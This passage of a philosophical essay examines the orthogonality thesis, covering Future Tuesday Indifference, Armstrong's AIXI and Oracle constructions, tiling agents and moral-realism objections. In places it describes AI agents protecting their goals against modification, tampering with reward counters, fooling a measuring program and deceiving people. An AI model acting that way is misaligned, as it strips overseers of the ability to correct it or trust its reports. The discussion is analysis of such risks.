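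This shows that irrationality and unintelligence are different defects. It does not show that agents at every level of ability can be irrational. Parfit stipulates that his man is otherwise normal, which does not rule out that agents acquire the missing sensitivity once they become intelligent enough. Anyone who believes either that they do or that they don't has to argue for it.

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", that the man need not be irrational. Richard Chappell summarises her defence and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street points out that Parfit's description leaves a lot open. Suppose the man's preferences change at midnight, so that he spends Tuesday regretting the operation. Then Monday's man plots to make Tuesday's man suffer, and Tuesday's man tries to undo the plot.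 It is almost as if a different person took over the body once a week, and the fault in Monday's man may be cruelty to somebody else.

Street considers a man, Indy, whose preferences stay the same all week. She suggests that some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain but remains calm about it, rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and on other days he is calm about Tuesday's pain too. Indy is very odd when imagined in this much detail, but it is hard to say what he has got wrong.

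Chappell replies that Street has changed the example. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could notice one morning that he no longer minded pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. His indifference doesn't depend on the day as such, because it follows a real difference in how pain affects him. Chappell therefore proposes a test with a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, with his mind altered so that he believes it is Wednesday and lacks his usual calm, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he is sensibly avoiding suffering and was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks, he is as irrational as Parfit said.

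The test shows that Indy seemed sensible largely because he didn't really suffer on Tuesdays. It is less decisive against the form of subjectivism about reasons that Street was defending. Someone who holds that view can say that an Indy who chooses Tuesday is stranger than before but still not mistaken. Chappell answers that the choice seems irrational. It does, but the two sides disagree about whether to trust that intuition. Bostrom's use of the case works whichever side is right.

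Street's view faces a harder test in the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who has perfectly consistent values and values making others suffer. Critics use the example against views like Street's, which seem to imply that this Caligula has good reason to torture people. Street accepts the implication. She thinks that if someone didn't care about the suffering of others, and could reflect on this clearly without any conflict among his values, there would be no ground for saying that he had a reason to relieve it. She can add that everyone else has strong reasons to stop him.

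Many people find this too much to accept, but it is hard to tell whether their horror is a sign that Caligula is overlooking a reason or just the ordinary response to a dangerous man. The paperclip example is useful because paperclips are dull. Anyone who thinks the maximiser is overlooking a reason has to say what that reason is, without relying on the feelings that a torturer arouses.

The Caligula example also shows little about intelligence. A person can have coherent values and be hopeless at planning, so a coherent Caligula need not be clever. An objectivist about reasons can accept that a clever Caligula could exist and will still say that he has every reason to stop.

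### Eminent scientists

Armstrong starts instead from real people. He notes that scientists and mathematicians are the stereotype of high intelligence, and that "their morality and ethics have been all over the map". The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was on the left and the mathematician John von Neumann on the right. Armstrong considers Charles Darwin very humanitarian, and Albert Einstein too, except in his private life. He calls the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral and Isaac Newton vindictive. His short list of scientists who showed evil behaviour includes Shirō Ishii, who ran the Japanese army's experiments on prisoners, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs.

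Armstrong claims only that these examples "hint" that high intelligence has no strong effect on ethics, and even that may be too strong. He picked about a dozen names for their variety, and he concedes that many scientists held entirely conventional views for their time. The list can't show whether intelligent people are kinder on average than others, because it includes only intelligent people. To find out, a researcher would need a large sample, a way to measure kindness and a comparison group.

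The scientists may not have differed much in their final goals, either. Newton was vindictive and Edison was ruthless in business, but both may have wanted what most people want, such as recognition and money, and been unpleasant about getting it. Oppenheimer and von Neumann could have disagreed about politics partly because they disagreed about the facts. All of them also had human brains and human childhoods, so they come from what Bostrom regards as a small part of the space of possible minds.

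Still, the lives of Ishii and Kaczynski show that high intelligence, by ordinary standards, does not guarantee decency. Someone who thinks that intelligence does guarantee it must set the threshold higher than any human has reached, where biographies can't test the claim. Armstrong raises this possibility for machines. He says nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to hold back because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

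### What an imaginary case can prove

Larson complains in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) that thought experiments like the paperclip maximiser reveal less about AI than about people's own intuitions and fears. He places the maximiser in a long tradition of thought experiments. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine large enough to walk around in, where a visitor would find only parts pushing other parts and nothing to explain a perception. Einstein, at 16, imagined keeping pace with a beam of light and wondered what he would see.

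Einstein's example eventually led to a theory that physicists could test, whereas philosophers still disagree about Leibniz's after three centuries. As a prediction about AI, the paperclip maximiser is more like Leibniz's machine, because no one has derived from it a measurement that would come out differently if the orthogonality thesis were false. The pebble-sorter example also relies almost entirely on the reader's intuitions.

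A defender of the thesis can reply that it is a claim about possibility, so it needs only one clear case. This works well against the view that every sufficiently intelligent agent must be kind, because a single intelligent and unkind agent would refute it, however rare such agents were. It supports the thesis itself less well, because the thesis covers more or less any goal. A clear case of a machine that wants paperclips would leave open whether one could want, say, justice.

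The case also has to be clear enough to show that such an agent is possible, and being easy to picture isn't enough. Anyone can picture a mathematician announcing the largest prime number to a cheering audience, although Euclid proved there isn't one. The scene seems possible because it leaves out the mathematics. The picture of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might likewise leave out some fact about how minds work that makes such an agent impossible. To rule that out, a defender has to describe how the agent would choose its actions, and the story of the aliens who pay for paperclips is an attempt to do that.

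## Why almost any goal could be joined to high intelligence

The weakest argument for the orthogonality thesis is based on the large number of possible minds. Much stronger arguments are based on how an agent with an arbitrary goal would choose its actions, and why it would keep that goal after thinking about it.

### The number of possible minds

Human beings all have much the same brain, but Yudkowsky argues in a 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. People who ask what AIs will want tend to overlook this variety and picture AIs as one kind of creature.

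He then counts the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, and gets roughly two to the power of a trillion. If even one of them has a certain property, the claim that no mind has it is false, so the claim has that many chances to be false. On this view, anyone who says that no intelligent mind could care only about paperclips runs a very high risk of being wrong.

But the chances are not independent. None of the infinitely many whole numbers has two different prime factorisations, because a single theorem rules this out for all of them. Geraschenko (2016) gives this example in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, and thinks there are probably theorems showing that enough intelligence rules out some goals. Yudkowsky allows for this in his essay by claiming only that, for almost any "logically consistent" property, there is a mind that has it. But the two sides disagree about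 whether great intelligence is consistent with a devotion to paperclips, and counting minds can't settle that.

The argument also seems to prove too much. Arbital's editors point out that it would support the existence of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds are probably possible, but one would expect them to be weak, hard to specify, or defective in other ways. Someone who finds a love of paperclips just as bizarre will expect the same of a paperclip maximiser. For them, the argument supports at best what the editors call an "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

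Yudkowsky conceded to Geraschenko that the argument may be "too crude to do more than act as an intuition pump", but it works well enough as one. If someone says a machine would never make paperclips all day because that wouldn't be fun, it's useful to ask whether every possible mind pursues fun.

### Facts and rankings

Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. To get from "It is sunny" to "I ought to go outside", a person needs something extra, such as the view that it is better to be warm than cold.

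Philosophers still argue about whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is". The case for orthogonality needs something much weaker, according to Arbital. It needs only a large class of plain facts that an agent can work out without ranking any outcome above any other. Anyone can find out whether it is sunny by looking out of the window. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" is also a question of plain fact, and so is "Which plan would produce the most?" (Hume also held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, but that is a further claim.)

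The standard rule for making decisions keeps facts and rankings in separate places. The agent works out the expected utility, EU, of each plan:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

Here P(outcome | plan) is the probability of an outcome if the agent follows the plan, U is the agent's utility function, and Σ means the agent sums over all possible outcomes. It then follows the plan with the highest total. The probabilities are predictions about the world. U is a free parameter, so the rule works the same way for any utility function.

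Suppose an agent has three plans. Plan A saves no lives and has a 50% chance of producing a million paperclips; otherwise it produces none. Plan B is certain to produce 300,000 paperclips and save 10 lives. Plan C produces no paperclips but has a 90% chance of saving 100 lives.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 | 0 |
| B | 300,000 | 10 |
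| C | 0 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |

A machine whose utility function is the number of paperclips prefers A to B and B to C. A machine whose utility function is the number of lives saved ranks them in the opposite order. A third machine might value only whether at least one person is saved. It would choose B, which scores 1, against 0.9 for C and 0 for A. All three could use the same predictions, and none has made a mistake about what would happen.

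Arbital's editors consider whether the 2 + 2 = 5 objection works here too. It works against a weak version of the argument, which says only that every ranking in a mind has some cause and that a different cause would produce a different ranking, because the same is true of beliefs about arithmetic. The formula better answers the objection, since an engineer can change U without making the machine's predictions less accurate, whereas making it believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would introduce errors into its predictions and leave it unable to count its paperclips correctly.

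The separation is less tidy than the formula suggests. An agent also has to decide which facts are worth finding out, and this depends on its goals, so the two machines would soon know different things. Suppose the paperclip machine could learn in advance whether plan A would work. It would follow A if the answer was yes and B if it was no, which would raise its expected total from 500,000 paperclips to 650,000, so it should investigate. The life-saving machine has no use for that information. It would rather know whether plan C would work, though this would raise its expected total only from 90 lives to 91.

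Arbital uses instrumental convergence to answer a possible objection, that a machine with such a narrow goal would have no curiosity about subjects like electromagnetism and so would end up ignorant and be overtaken by more inquisitive agents. A critic who says the machine would make more paperclips if it studied electromagnetism has described a better plan for making paperclips. A machine at least as clever as the critic would see this too, and could study electromagnetism without valuing science for its own sake.

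This seems right when the benefits of research are foreseeable. When they aren't, the machine could still do some open-ended research because such research has often proved useful. It is less clear whether it would do enough. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, warn that agents that maximise expected utility may explore too little. Methods that force them to explore usually lower their expected utility, so they may remove those methods if they can. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake might therefore have some advantage. But the problem affects maximisers of any kind, so a machine devoted to saving lives would face it as much as one devoted to paperclips.

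### From paid work to unpaid work

The example of aliens who pay for paperclips supports the same point without a formula. Their money gives people a reason to find out which plan would produce the most paperclips, but it doesn't make the question any easier. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake should therefore be able to answer it just as well.

Geraschenko objects that this looks like a claim about how hard various goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold. That fairly describes what the story establishes by itself. The people in it still have ordinary human goals and want money for the usual reasons, so the story shows that a mind can plan brilliantly for paperclips, but not that a mind can have paperclips as its final goal.

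The decision rule fills part of this gap. If having a final goal just means choosing actions by a utility function, then a machine whose utility function U is the number of paperclips has that goal. A critic can say that really wanting something takes more, perhaps some feeling of satisfaction. But to put the strong form of the thesis in doubt, the critic would also have to explain why a machine without that feeling would be worse at making paperclips.

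Armstrong tries to close the gap another way. A person with a gun to their head will fill in forms or solve equations with great care, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. He suggests putting the gunman and the victim inside one machine. The gunman can be a simple program that measures progress towards some goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system if there isn't enough. The victim is the rest of the system, which needs human-level intelligence and a strong wish to survive. Seen from outside, the whole machine pursues whatever goal the program measures, without anyone else paying or threatening it.

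The victim still doesn't want paperclips, and might use its intelligence to disable the gunman or fool the measurement. Armstrong replies that if the victim is anything like a human, it will soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. This analogy with humans is weak support for a general claim about minds. A machine whose own wishes conflict with the goal it is forced to pursue is also the sort of twisted agent that the strong form says is unnecessary. The construction better supports the weak form, and the case for goals that are easy to measure.

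### Armstrong's constructions

Armstrong's more ambitious arguments start with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards the programs that have made a wrong prediction, and uses the rest to choose the action with the highest expected total reward. According to Armstrong, no other reward-maximising agent can outperform AIXI by more than a fixed constant.

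AIXI works the same way whatever the reward is for. Someone who can measure paperclips could tie the reward to the measurement and get an extremely capable agent that acts to increase the reading. Armstrong concludes that the thesis seems true "in the extreme theoretical case".

One problem with relying on AIXI is that the agent seeks high readings, so it might prefer to tamper with the counter. Everitt and colleagues use a more general mathematical framework, which allows utility functions that also take the agent's own actions into account, and they say this can help prevent such tampering. But even these functions score the agent's history of actions and observations, not the state of the world directly.

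The other problem is that no computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, so nobody could ever build it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as if it stood outside its environment. Such an agent can model the environment in every detail and never has to reason about its own parts. Any real agent is part of the world it is trying to predict, so its model has to fit inside that world. Yudkowsky himself called AIXI "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power, because it couldn't recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked him for a proof in the comments on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, but they did not settle the matter there.

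Armstrong therefore asks what would happen if a super-agent like AIXI, with some goal G, tried to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. If it succeeded, the AI it designed would be a possible real-world agent with that goal, even though the designer itself is impossible. This is correct, but someone who thinks no such agent can exist will say that the super-agent would fail.

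His reply is to spell out how much that person would have to believe. Anyone who denies the thesis for a goal G must accept, among other things, that:

- no efficient real-world algorithm could have goal G
- a being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one
- a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and extensive knowledge of AI
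- a highly motivated human society with plenty of resources could not achieve G itself
- no alien society could do so either
- no pattern of rewards in training could produce an efficient agent that pursued G
- no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims" and says that the later ones all follow from the first and merely illustrate how strong it is. So they aren't seven separate pieces of evidence, and someone who is comfortable with the first has no new reason to worry about the rest. The later claims are still useful because some are easier to judge. Few people have a view about the set of all efficient algorithms, but most would find it absurd to say that a rich and determined society couldn't make a lot of paperclips.

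In that case, Armstrong is treating the society as the algorithm. He allows that its motivation might be a threat from a powerful and truthful being. The society would then pass his informal test for having a goal, because it would end up with paperclips from many different starting positions. But its members would want paperclips only as a means to survival. A critic could accept that any society can make paperclips under threat and still deny that any agent could want them for their own sake. The same objection applies to the example of the paying aliens.

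Armstrong's best construction uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose engineers connect an Oracle to an AI of roughly human intelligence whose goal is to maximise paperclips. The second AI asks the Oracle what would result from each of its possible decisions, then chooses the one that would lead to the most paperclips. The combined system is a superintelligent agent with a goal that the Oracle does not have.

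The construction needs a human-level AI that wants paperclips. Armstrong thinks that anyone who can build a human-level AI could give it any goal a human has ever had, for instance by copying that human's brain in software. For odder goals, he suggests starting with a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". He admits this is more speculative.

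To resist the argument, a critic has to say that nobody could build an Oracle. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because any superintelligence must be able to predict and compare the consequences of its actions. The critic would have to hold that only agents with certain goals can have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed. A critic might answer that a real superintelligence would have its own aims and would mislead a machine that wanted paperclips. A particular system might be unwilling to answer truthfully, but it isn't obvious why every system that can make good predictions would have to be.

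The Oracle construction supports the weak form of the thesis better than the strong form. A human-level AI that had to consult an Oracle about each decision would be slow and sometimes ask the wrong questions, so it might well be less capable than a superintelligence with a single set of goals.

Some of Armstrong's other constructions are closer to tricks, as he says himself. An AI that loves people might make paperclips for a day in return for something good enough afterwards. Its owners could switch it off that evening and start a fresh copy the next morning. Anyone who denies that this could work has to say that an algorithm can do certain things if it will survive the day, but that no algorithm can do them if it won't. A very intelligent AI might see through the offer, though, and even if the trick worked, making paperclips would be the owners' goal, not the AI's.

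Armstrong notes that anyone with goal G who builds a superintelligence will want it to share G, and will look for ways to stop its goals from drifting. If all superintelligences came to share a few goals, they would have to do so even when their builders foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. The same would have to be true of agents that improved themselves step by step while trying to keep their goals.

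### Whether a goal would survive reflection

Many people accept that a machine could start with the goal of making paperclips, but expect it to abandon that goal once it became intelligent enough to examine it. The usual reply is a story about Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does and refuses it, because taking it would lead him to murder people, which he now regards as bad. A paperclip maximiser that considered rewriting itself to care about human welfare would refuse for the same kind of reason, because its future self would make fewer paperclips.

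The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals in this way. Everitt and colleagues formalised his argument mathematically and found that it holds only for one of the three kinds of agent they distinguish. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can press one of two buttons. Either way, it makes 10 paperclips today. The first button leaves its goal alone, so it will make 10 more tomorrow. The second changes its goal to baking cakes, so it will bake 10 cakes tomorrow.

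- A "realistic" agent predicts that it would bake cakes tomorrow and judges that future by the goal it has now. The first button gives it 20 paperclips and the second gives it 10, so it presses the first.
- An "ignorant" agent doesn't take into account that the second button would change its behaviour. It expects 20 paperclips either way and may press the second button by accident.
- A "hedonistic" agent judges tomorrow by whatever goal it will have tomorrow. Cakes will please it then as much as paperclips would have, so it doesn't mind which button it presses. It would be delighted to find a third button that gave it a goal that every outcome satisfies perfectly.

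One example of a hedonistic agent is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens, so it no longer needs to win. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because it would foresee that its future self would play worse.

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the available actions that best serve its original goal, every later version of it will keep doing so, even though it could rewrite itself at any time. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), assumed that the agent would modify itself only if it strictly gained from the change. Everitt and colleagues removed that assumption.

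The proof matters for the orthogonality thesis because it requires so little of the goal. The goal need not be sensible or kind, and a rule based on paperclips works as well as one based on human welfare. But the proof assumes that the agent always knows exactly how a modification would change it and always finds the best plan. The authors call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goal, since they are defined to pursue it. The theorem describes what an ideal goal-preserving agent would do, but leaves open how closely a real machine could approach it.

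The reflection argument answers the 2 + 2 = 5 objection better than the argument from mind space does. Arbital's editors imagine a mind that thinks the sky is green and refuses to become a mind that thinks it is blue, because it currently considers that belief false. The case resembles Gandhi's refusal of the pill, except that an agent that wants to know the colour of the sky has a reason to look up and let the answer change its belief. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to let an observation change its goal, because it wouldn't expect that to lead to more paperclips.

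Geraschenko raises a different objection, that the Gandhi argument suggests agents will try to keep their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while they do so. An agent with circular preferences about fruit might try hard to keep them, but it would also pay a little for each swap, repeatedly end up with the fruit it started with, and grow steadily poorer. So stability alone doesn't show that a goal is compatible with great ability. A defender of orthogonality also needs the earlier argument that a paperclip maximiser can plan as well as anyone else.

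Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rational agents don't need to protect their goals. They claim that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the steps needed for a goal it still has. If it gives up the goal of painting a wall or making paperclips, it hasn't failed while it still has the goal, and by the time the work is left undone, it no longer has that goal.

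One critic answered with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she knows this and doesn't press it, the critic says, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is neglecting something she needs to do to get one. This seems the better view of Marian. In the online discussion of the article, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and says the argument is not a prediction that AIs will change their goals. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require settling the dispute, because it needs only a possible agent that judges the future by its present goal, whether or not rationality requires every agent to do so.

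### Agents that build cleverer agents

Gandhi can easily predict what he would do after taking the pill, but an agent that builds a more intelligent successor can't work out in advance everything the successor will decide. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. Researchers call an agent "tiling" if it can pass its important properties on to its successors, and they to theirs, as the same tile repeats across a floor.

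Early work on this problem considered agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent would like to prove that any conclusion its successor reaches is true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. So the agent can't prove this about a successor that uses the same axioms. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. If the agent could prove it only about successors with weaker axioms, each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

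Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with some results about agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use updateless decision theory, which means, roughly, that they do what they would have wanted to commit to before they learned what situation they were in.

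The first result assumes that an agent chooses a complete policy all at once, with a response to every situation it might meet, and that only its outward behaviour affects how well things go. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, another produces the same behaviour without any rewriting, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself. The authors find this unsatisfying because an agent that has planned every response in advance has no later decisions left to trust.

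Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that makes its decisions one at a time. It doesn't know what it will choose later, only that it will choose by the same rule. They prove that this agent also has no positive reason to rewrite itself, but they need five assumptions. One is that each rewrite can change the agent's response to only one situation. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their results as sketches, and expect even the next round of improvements to be "woefully unrealistic".

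Research on tiling agents also leaves the utility function as a free choice, and Arbital's editors take that as evidence for the thesis. They reported that, as of early 2017, the best designs needed computing time that grew roughly as a double exponential, too fast for any practical use. If a problem of size n took 2^(2^n) steps, for instance, going from size 5 to size 6 would raise the number of steps from about 4 billion to about 18 billion billion. They argue that someone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life must think researchers could make these designs efficient for agents that protect life, but never for agents that make paperclips.

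The free choice of utility function is evidence that almost any goal could be joined to high intelligence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers wrote the utility function as a letter and looked for theorems that held whatever function it stood for. This kind of mathematics would not reveal whether some goals require more resources than others from an efficient machine with limited memory.

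### How much a goal might cost

Christiano's doubts are about this kind of loss of efficiency. In the comments on Arbital, he says the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal. He finds even that "a bit dicey", and it has no bearing on efficiency. Yudkowsky's standard of 95% efficiency allows for a small loss, but Christiano suggests several ways the loss might be larger or might never disappear.

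One possibility is that powerful agents contain many internal processes, some of which are good mainly at spreading themselves. An agent with a definite goal would have to keep suppressing them, while an agent that wanted only to expand its own influence could let them compete and change its character. Another is that some of the most useful algorithms are built to optimise what an agent senses, and that redirecting them towards the outside world takes a constant share of the agent's resources. If that share were 20%, the thesis would fail both Yudkowsky's test and Christiano's. If it were 3%, the thesis would pass Yudkowsky's test but still fail Christiano's, which is stricter and rules out any lasting shortfall.

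He also questions the decision rule's assumption that the goal can sit in one small part of the machine, leaving everything else free to work on any problem. Perhaps large systems can't work like that. If their many parts must each reflect the goal to some extent, then a goal that needs more information to describe takes at least slightly more resources to pursue. An agent could try to save space with a pointer, such as "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even a pointer might take up more space than the simplest goals do.

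Christiano doesn't claim that any of this is true. He says he would lack confidence even if he couldn't think of a counterexample, because "we really don't know what's going on here". The possibilities he raises also wouldn't make machines kind. Arbital's editors report him as giving significant probability, though less than half, to the view that only some goals can remain stable in powerful AIs with limited resources. Those goals might all be about the agent's own sense data, because they are the only ones people can adequately supervise when retraining a system. In that case a true paperclip maximiser would be impossible, but a machine whose goal was the highest possible reading on a paperclip counter might be possible.

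## Whether intelligence would discover moral truth and be moved by it

Many people expect a more intelligent machine to be a more moral one, which Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, call an "unspoken assumption". Spelled out, it becomes the main philosophical objection to the orthogonality thesis:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes.
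2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
3. Knowing them would motivate any agent to act on them, strongly enough to override its other aims.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would not devote itself to paperclips.

The paper *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls an argument of this kind the "motivating belief objection". But *Against Coercion* also notes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. An agent might therefore know a moral law and break it, so moral realism supports the conclusion only if the AI would also discover the moral truths and be moved to act on them.

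In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the full combination "the Moral Realism Tall Order". He notes that if it held, the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter worked for the good. He is sceptical, but gives it a probability above zero.

Even if the argument worked, the outcome might not be good for people. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that supposes pleasure is the only thing that matters. A moral superintelligence would then have reason to turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are probably far from the best design. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies are used to produce pleasure.

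If moral realism is false, the argument fails at its first step. But defenders of orthogonality would be unwise to rely on that. Dung (2024) reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism in a 2020 survey of philosophers. A stronger defence is to grant that there are moral truths and consider what an intelligent agent would do about them.

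### Whether a very intelligent agent would know moral truths

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, has argued that intelligence would lead an AI to discover moral truth and be moved by it. An AI able to take over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that there can't be a married bachelor. Nobody learns such things by observation. Adelstein thinks a mind that can work out truths about numbers and about what is possible should be able to work out moral truths too. He regards skill at choosing means to ends as one part of a general ability to reason, so he thinks an AI with only that part would be as odd as one that reasoned well about every object except black holes.

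Adelstein thinks humans offer a precedent. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners reproduce, but people have used those brains to work out, among other things, that pain matters whatever day it falls on. He gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%.

The comparison with mathematics overlooks the different consequences of mistakes. A paperclip maximiser that gets its calculus wrong will build worse factories, so it has a reason to find the error. If it wrongly believes that cruelty is acceptable, its factories will run just as well. It may therefore have no use for finding out what is right, although knowing what people believe is right would help it bargain with them or deceive them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it far from obvious that a machine could master moral philosophy for this purpose and never use it to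 question its own goal, though he accepts that it is possible. Similarly, a historian can know medieval astrology thoroughly without using it to make decisions.

An agent might also be unable to grasp moral truths. Bostrom suggests that it could plan flawlessly and still lack some faculty needed to fully understand moral facts. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival, not truth, so it could favour false but useful beliefs. Plantinga's argument is very controversial, and AI developers would presumably want their systems to have true beliefs. But Bostrom's suggestion requires only that a machine could get what it wants without true beliefs about morality.

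The missing faculty is harder to identify. It might be the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, without which a machine might not see why they matter. Adelstein answers that a very intelligent machine would probably try to acquire that capacity, just as people might try a new experience if many aliens told them it was the best thing there is. This answer assumes the machine is already looking for what is good.

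One of Adelstein's readers, a fellow moral realist, doubted that reasoning would lead every agent to the same conclusions. The reader compared possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together as well as they can. Reasoning draws a thinker towards one of the centres, but nothing shows which one is true. False beliefs about what is possible may turn out to contradict themselves, whereas a devotion to paperclips seems consistent. Adelstein replied that reasoning can reveal deep new truths as well as make beliefs fit together. Whether it can is probably the crux of the dispute about moral knowledge, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

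The orthogonality thesis is about goals, so it could be true even if a superintelligence would discover moral truth. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be the best at answering the question "What ought I to do?" and at writing ethics papers, but have no motive to follow its own advice. In a summary for general readers, Dung mentions Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This may be evidence that cleverer people reason better about morality, but these scientists presumably already cared about other people, so we can't tell from their example how intelligence would affect an agent that didn't.

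Chatbots can already discuss ethics sensibly, but this does not show that they have moral goals. A paperclip maximiser that wanted people to trust it would give equally good answers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a conversation about a superintelligent computer whose only aim is to cure cancer as fast as possible. When the user asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research, the model refused and gave the right moral reasons. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) treats a model's grasp of ethics and human intentions in the paperclip scenario as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, which confuses understanding ethics with having moral goals.

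Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it could derive moral principles, intended to act on them, and could revise them when it found inconsistencies. Great intelligence might help a machine derive principles and spot inconsistencies without giving it any intention to do what is right.

### Whether knowing moral truths would motivate it

Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes there is a café round the corner will go there only if they want something from it. On this view, someone who learns that they ought to give to charity will likewise give only if they want to do what they ought, or want something else that giving would achieve. Hume even wrote, in a remark that Arbital's editors quote, that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch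 on his finger.

If Hume was right, the objection to orthogonality fails, because the paperclip maximiser has no desire to be moral. But his theory is controversial, and Bostrom suggests three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

An agent's existing desires could be strong enough to override any motivation that its beliefs produce. A smoker may feel some motivation to quit because she believes she ought to, and still light another cigarette. Similarly, a machine might have a faint motivation to be kind and a far stronger one to make paperclips. It would then behave almost exactly as if it wanted only paperclips. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* predicts that a staunch moral realist will reply that true moral beliefs are most likely to override everything else. That claim needs a separate argument, since people often do things they believe to be wrong.

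Bostrom also suggests that a machine might be highly intelligent yet lack the beliefs that motivate on their own. Perhaps nobody could fully understand why cruelty is wrong and remain cruel, but given the doubts about moral knowledge, some machines might never reach that understanding.

Finally, a very intelligent system might be so alien that it had nothing much like human beliefs and desires, so a theory about what beliefs do would not apply to it. This suggestion is the hardest to assess, partly because it is unclear what counts as belief-like. Any system that predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them seems to have states that function roughly like beliefs and desires.

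Critics of orthogonality can appeal to internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. In the 2020 survey, about 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45% favoured its rival, externalism. If holding one view were independent of holding the other, about 27% would favour both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

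Many versions of internalism are also too weak to rule out a paperclip maximiser. On some, moral judgements are guaranteed to motivate only those who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the machine may be neither. On others, stronger motives can override moral ones. Dung therefore considers a strong version, on which nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it, and argues that even this doesn't rule out the machine.

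The standard challenge to strong internalism is the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well, and may even teach it, but doesn't care about morality at all. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that an amoralist who calls cruelty "wrong" isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong, and may mean only that other people call it wrong. On their view, he fails to make a moral judgement because he lacks moral motivation, however intelligent he is.

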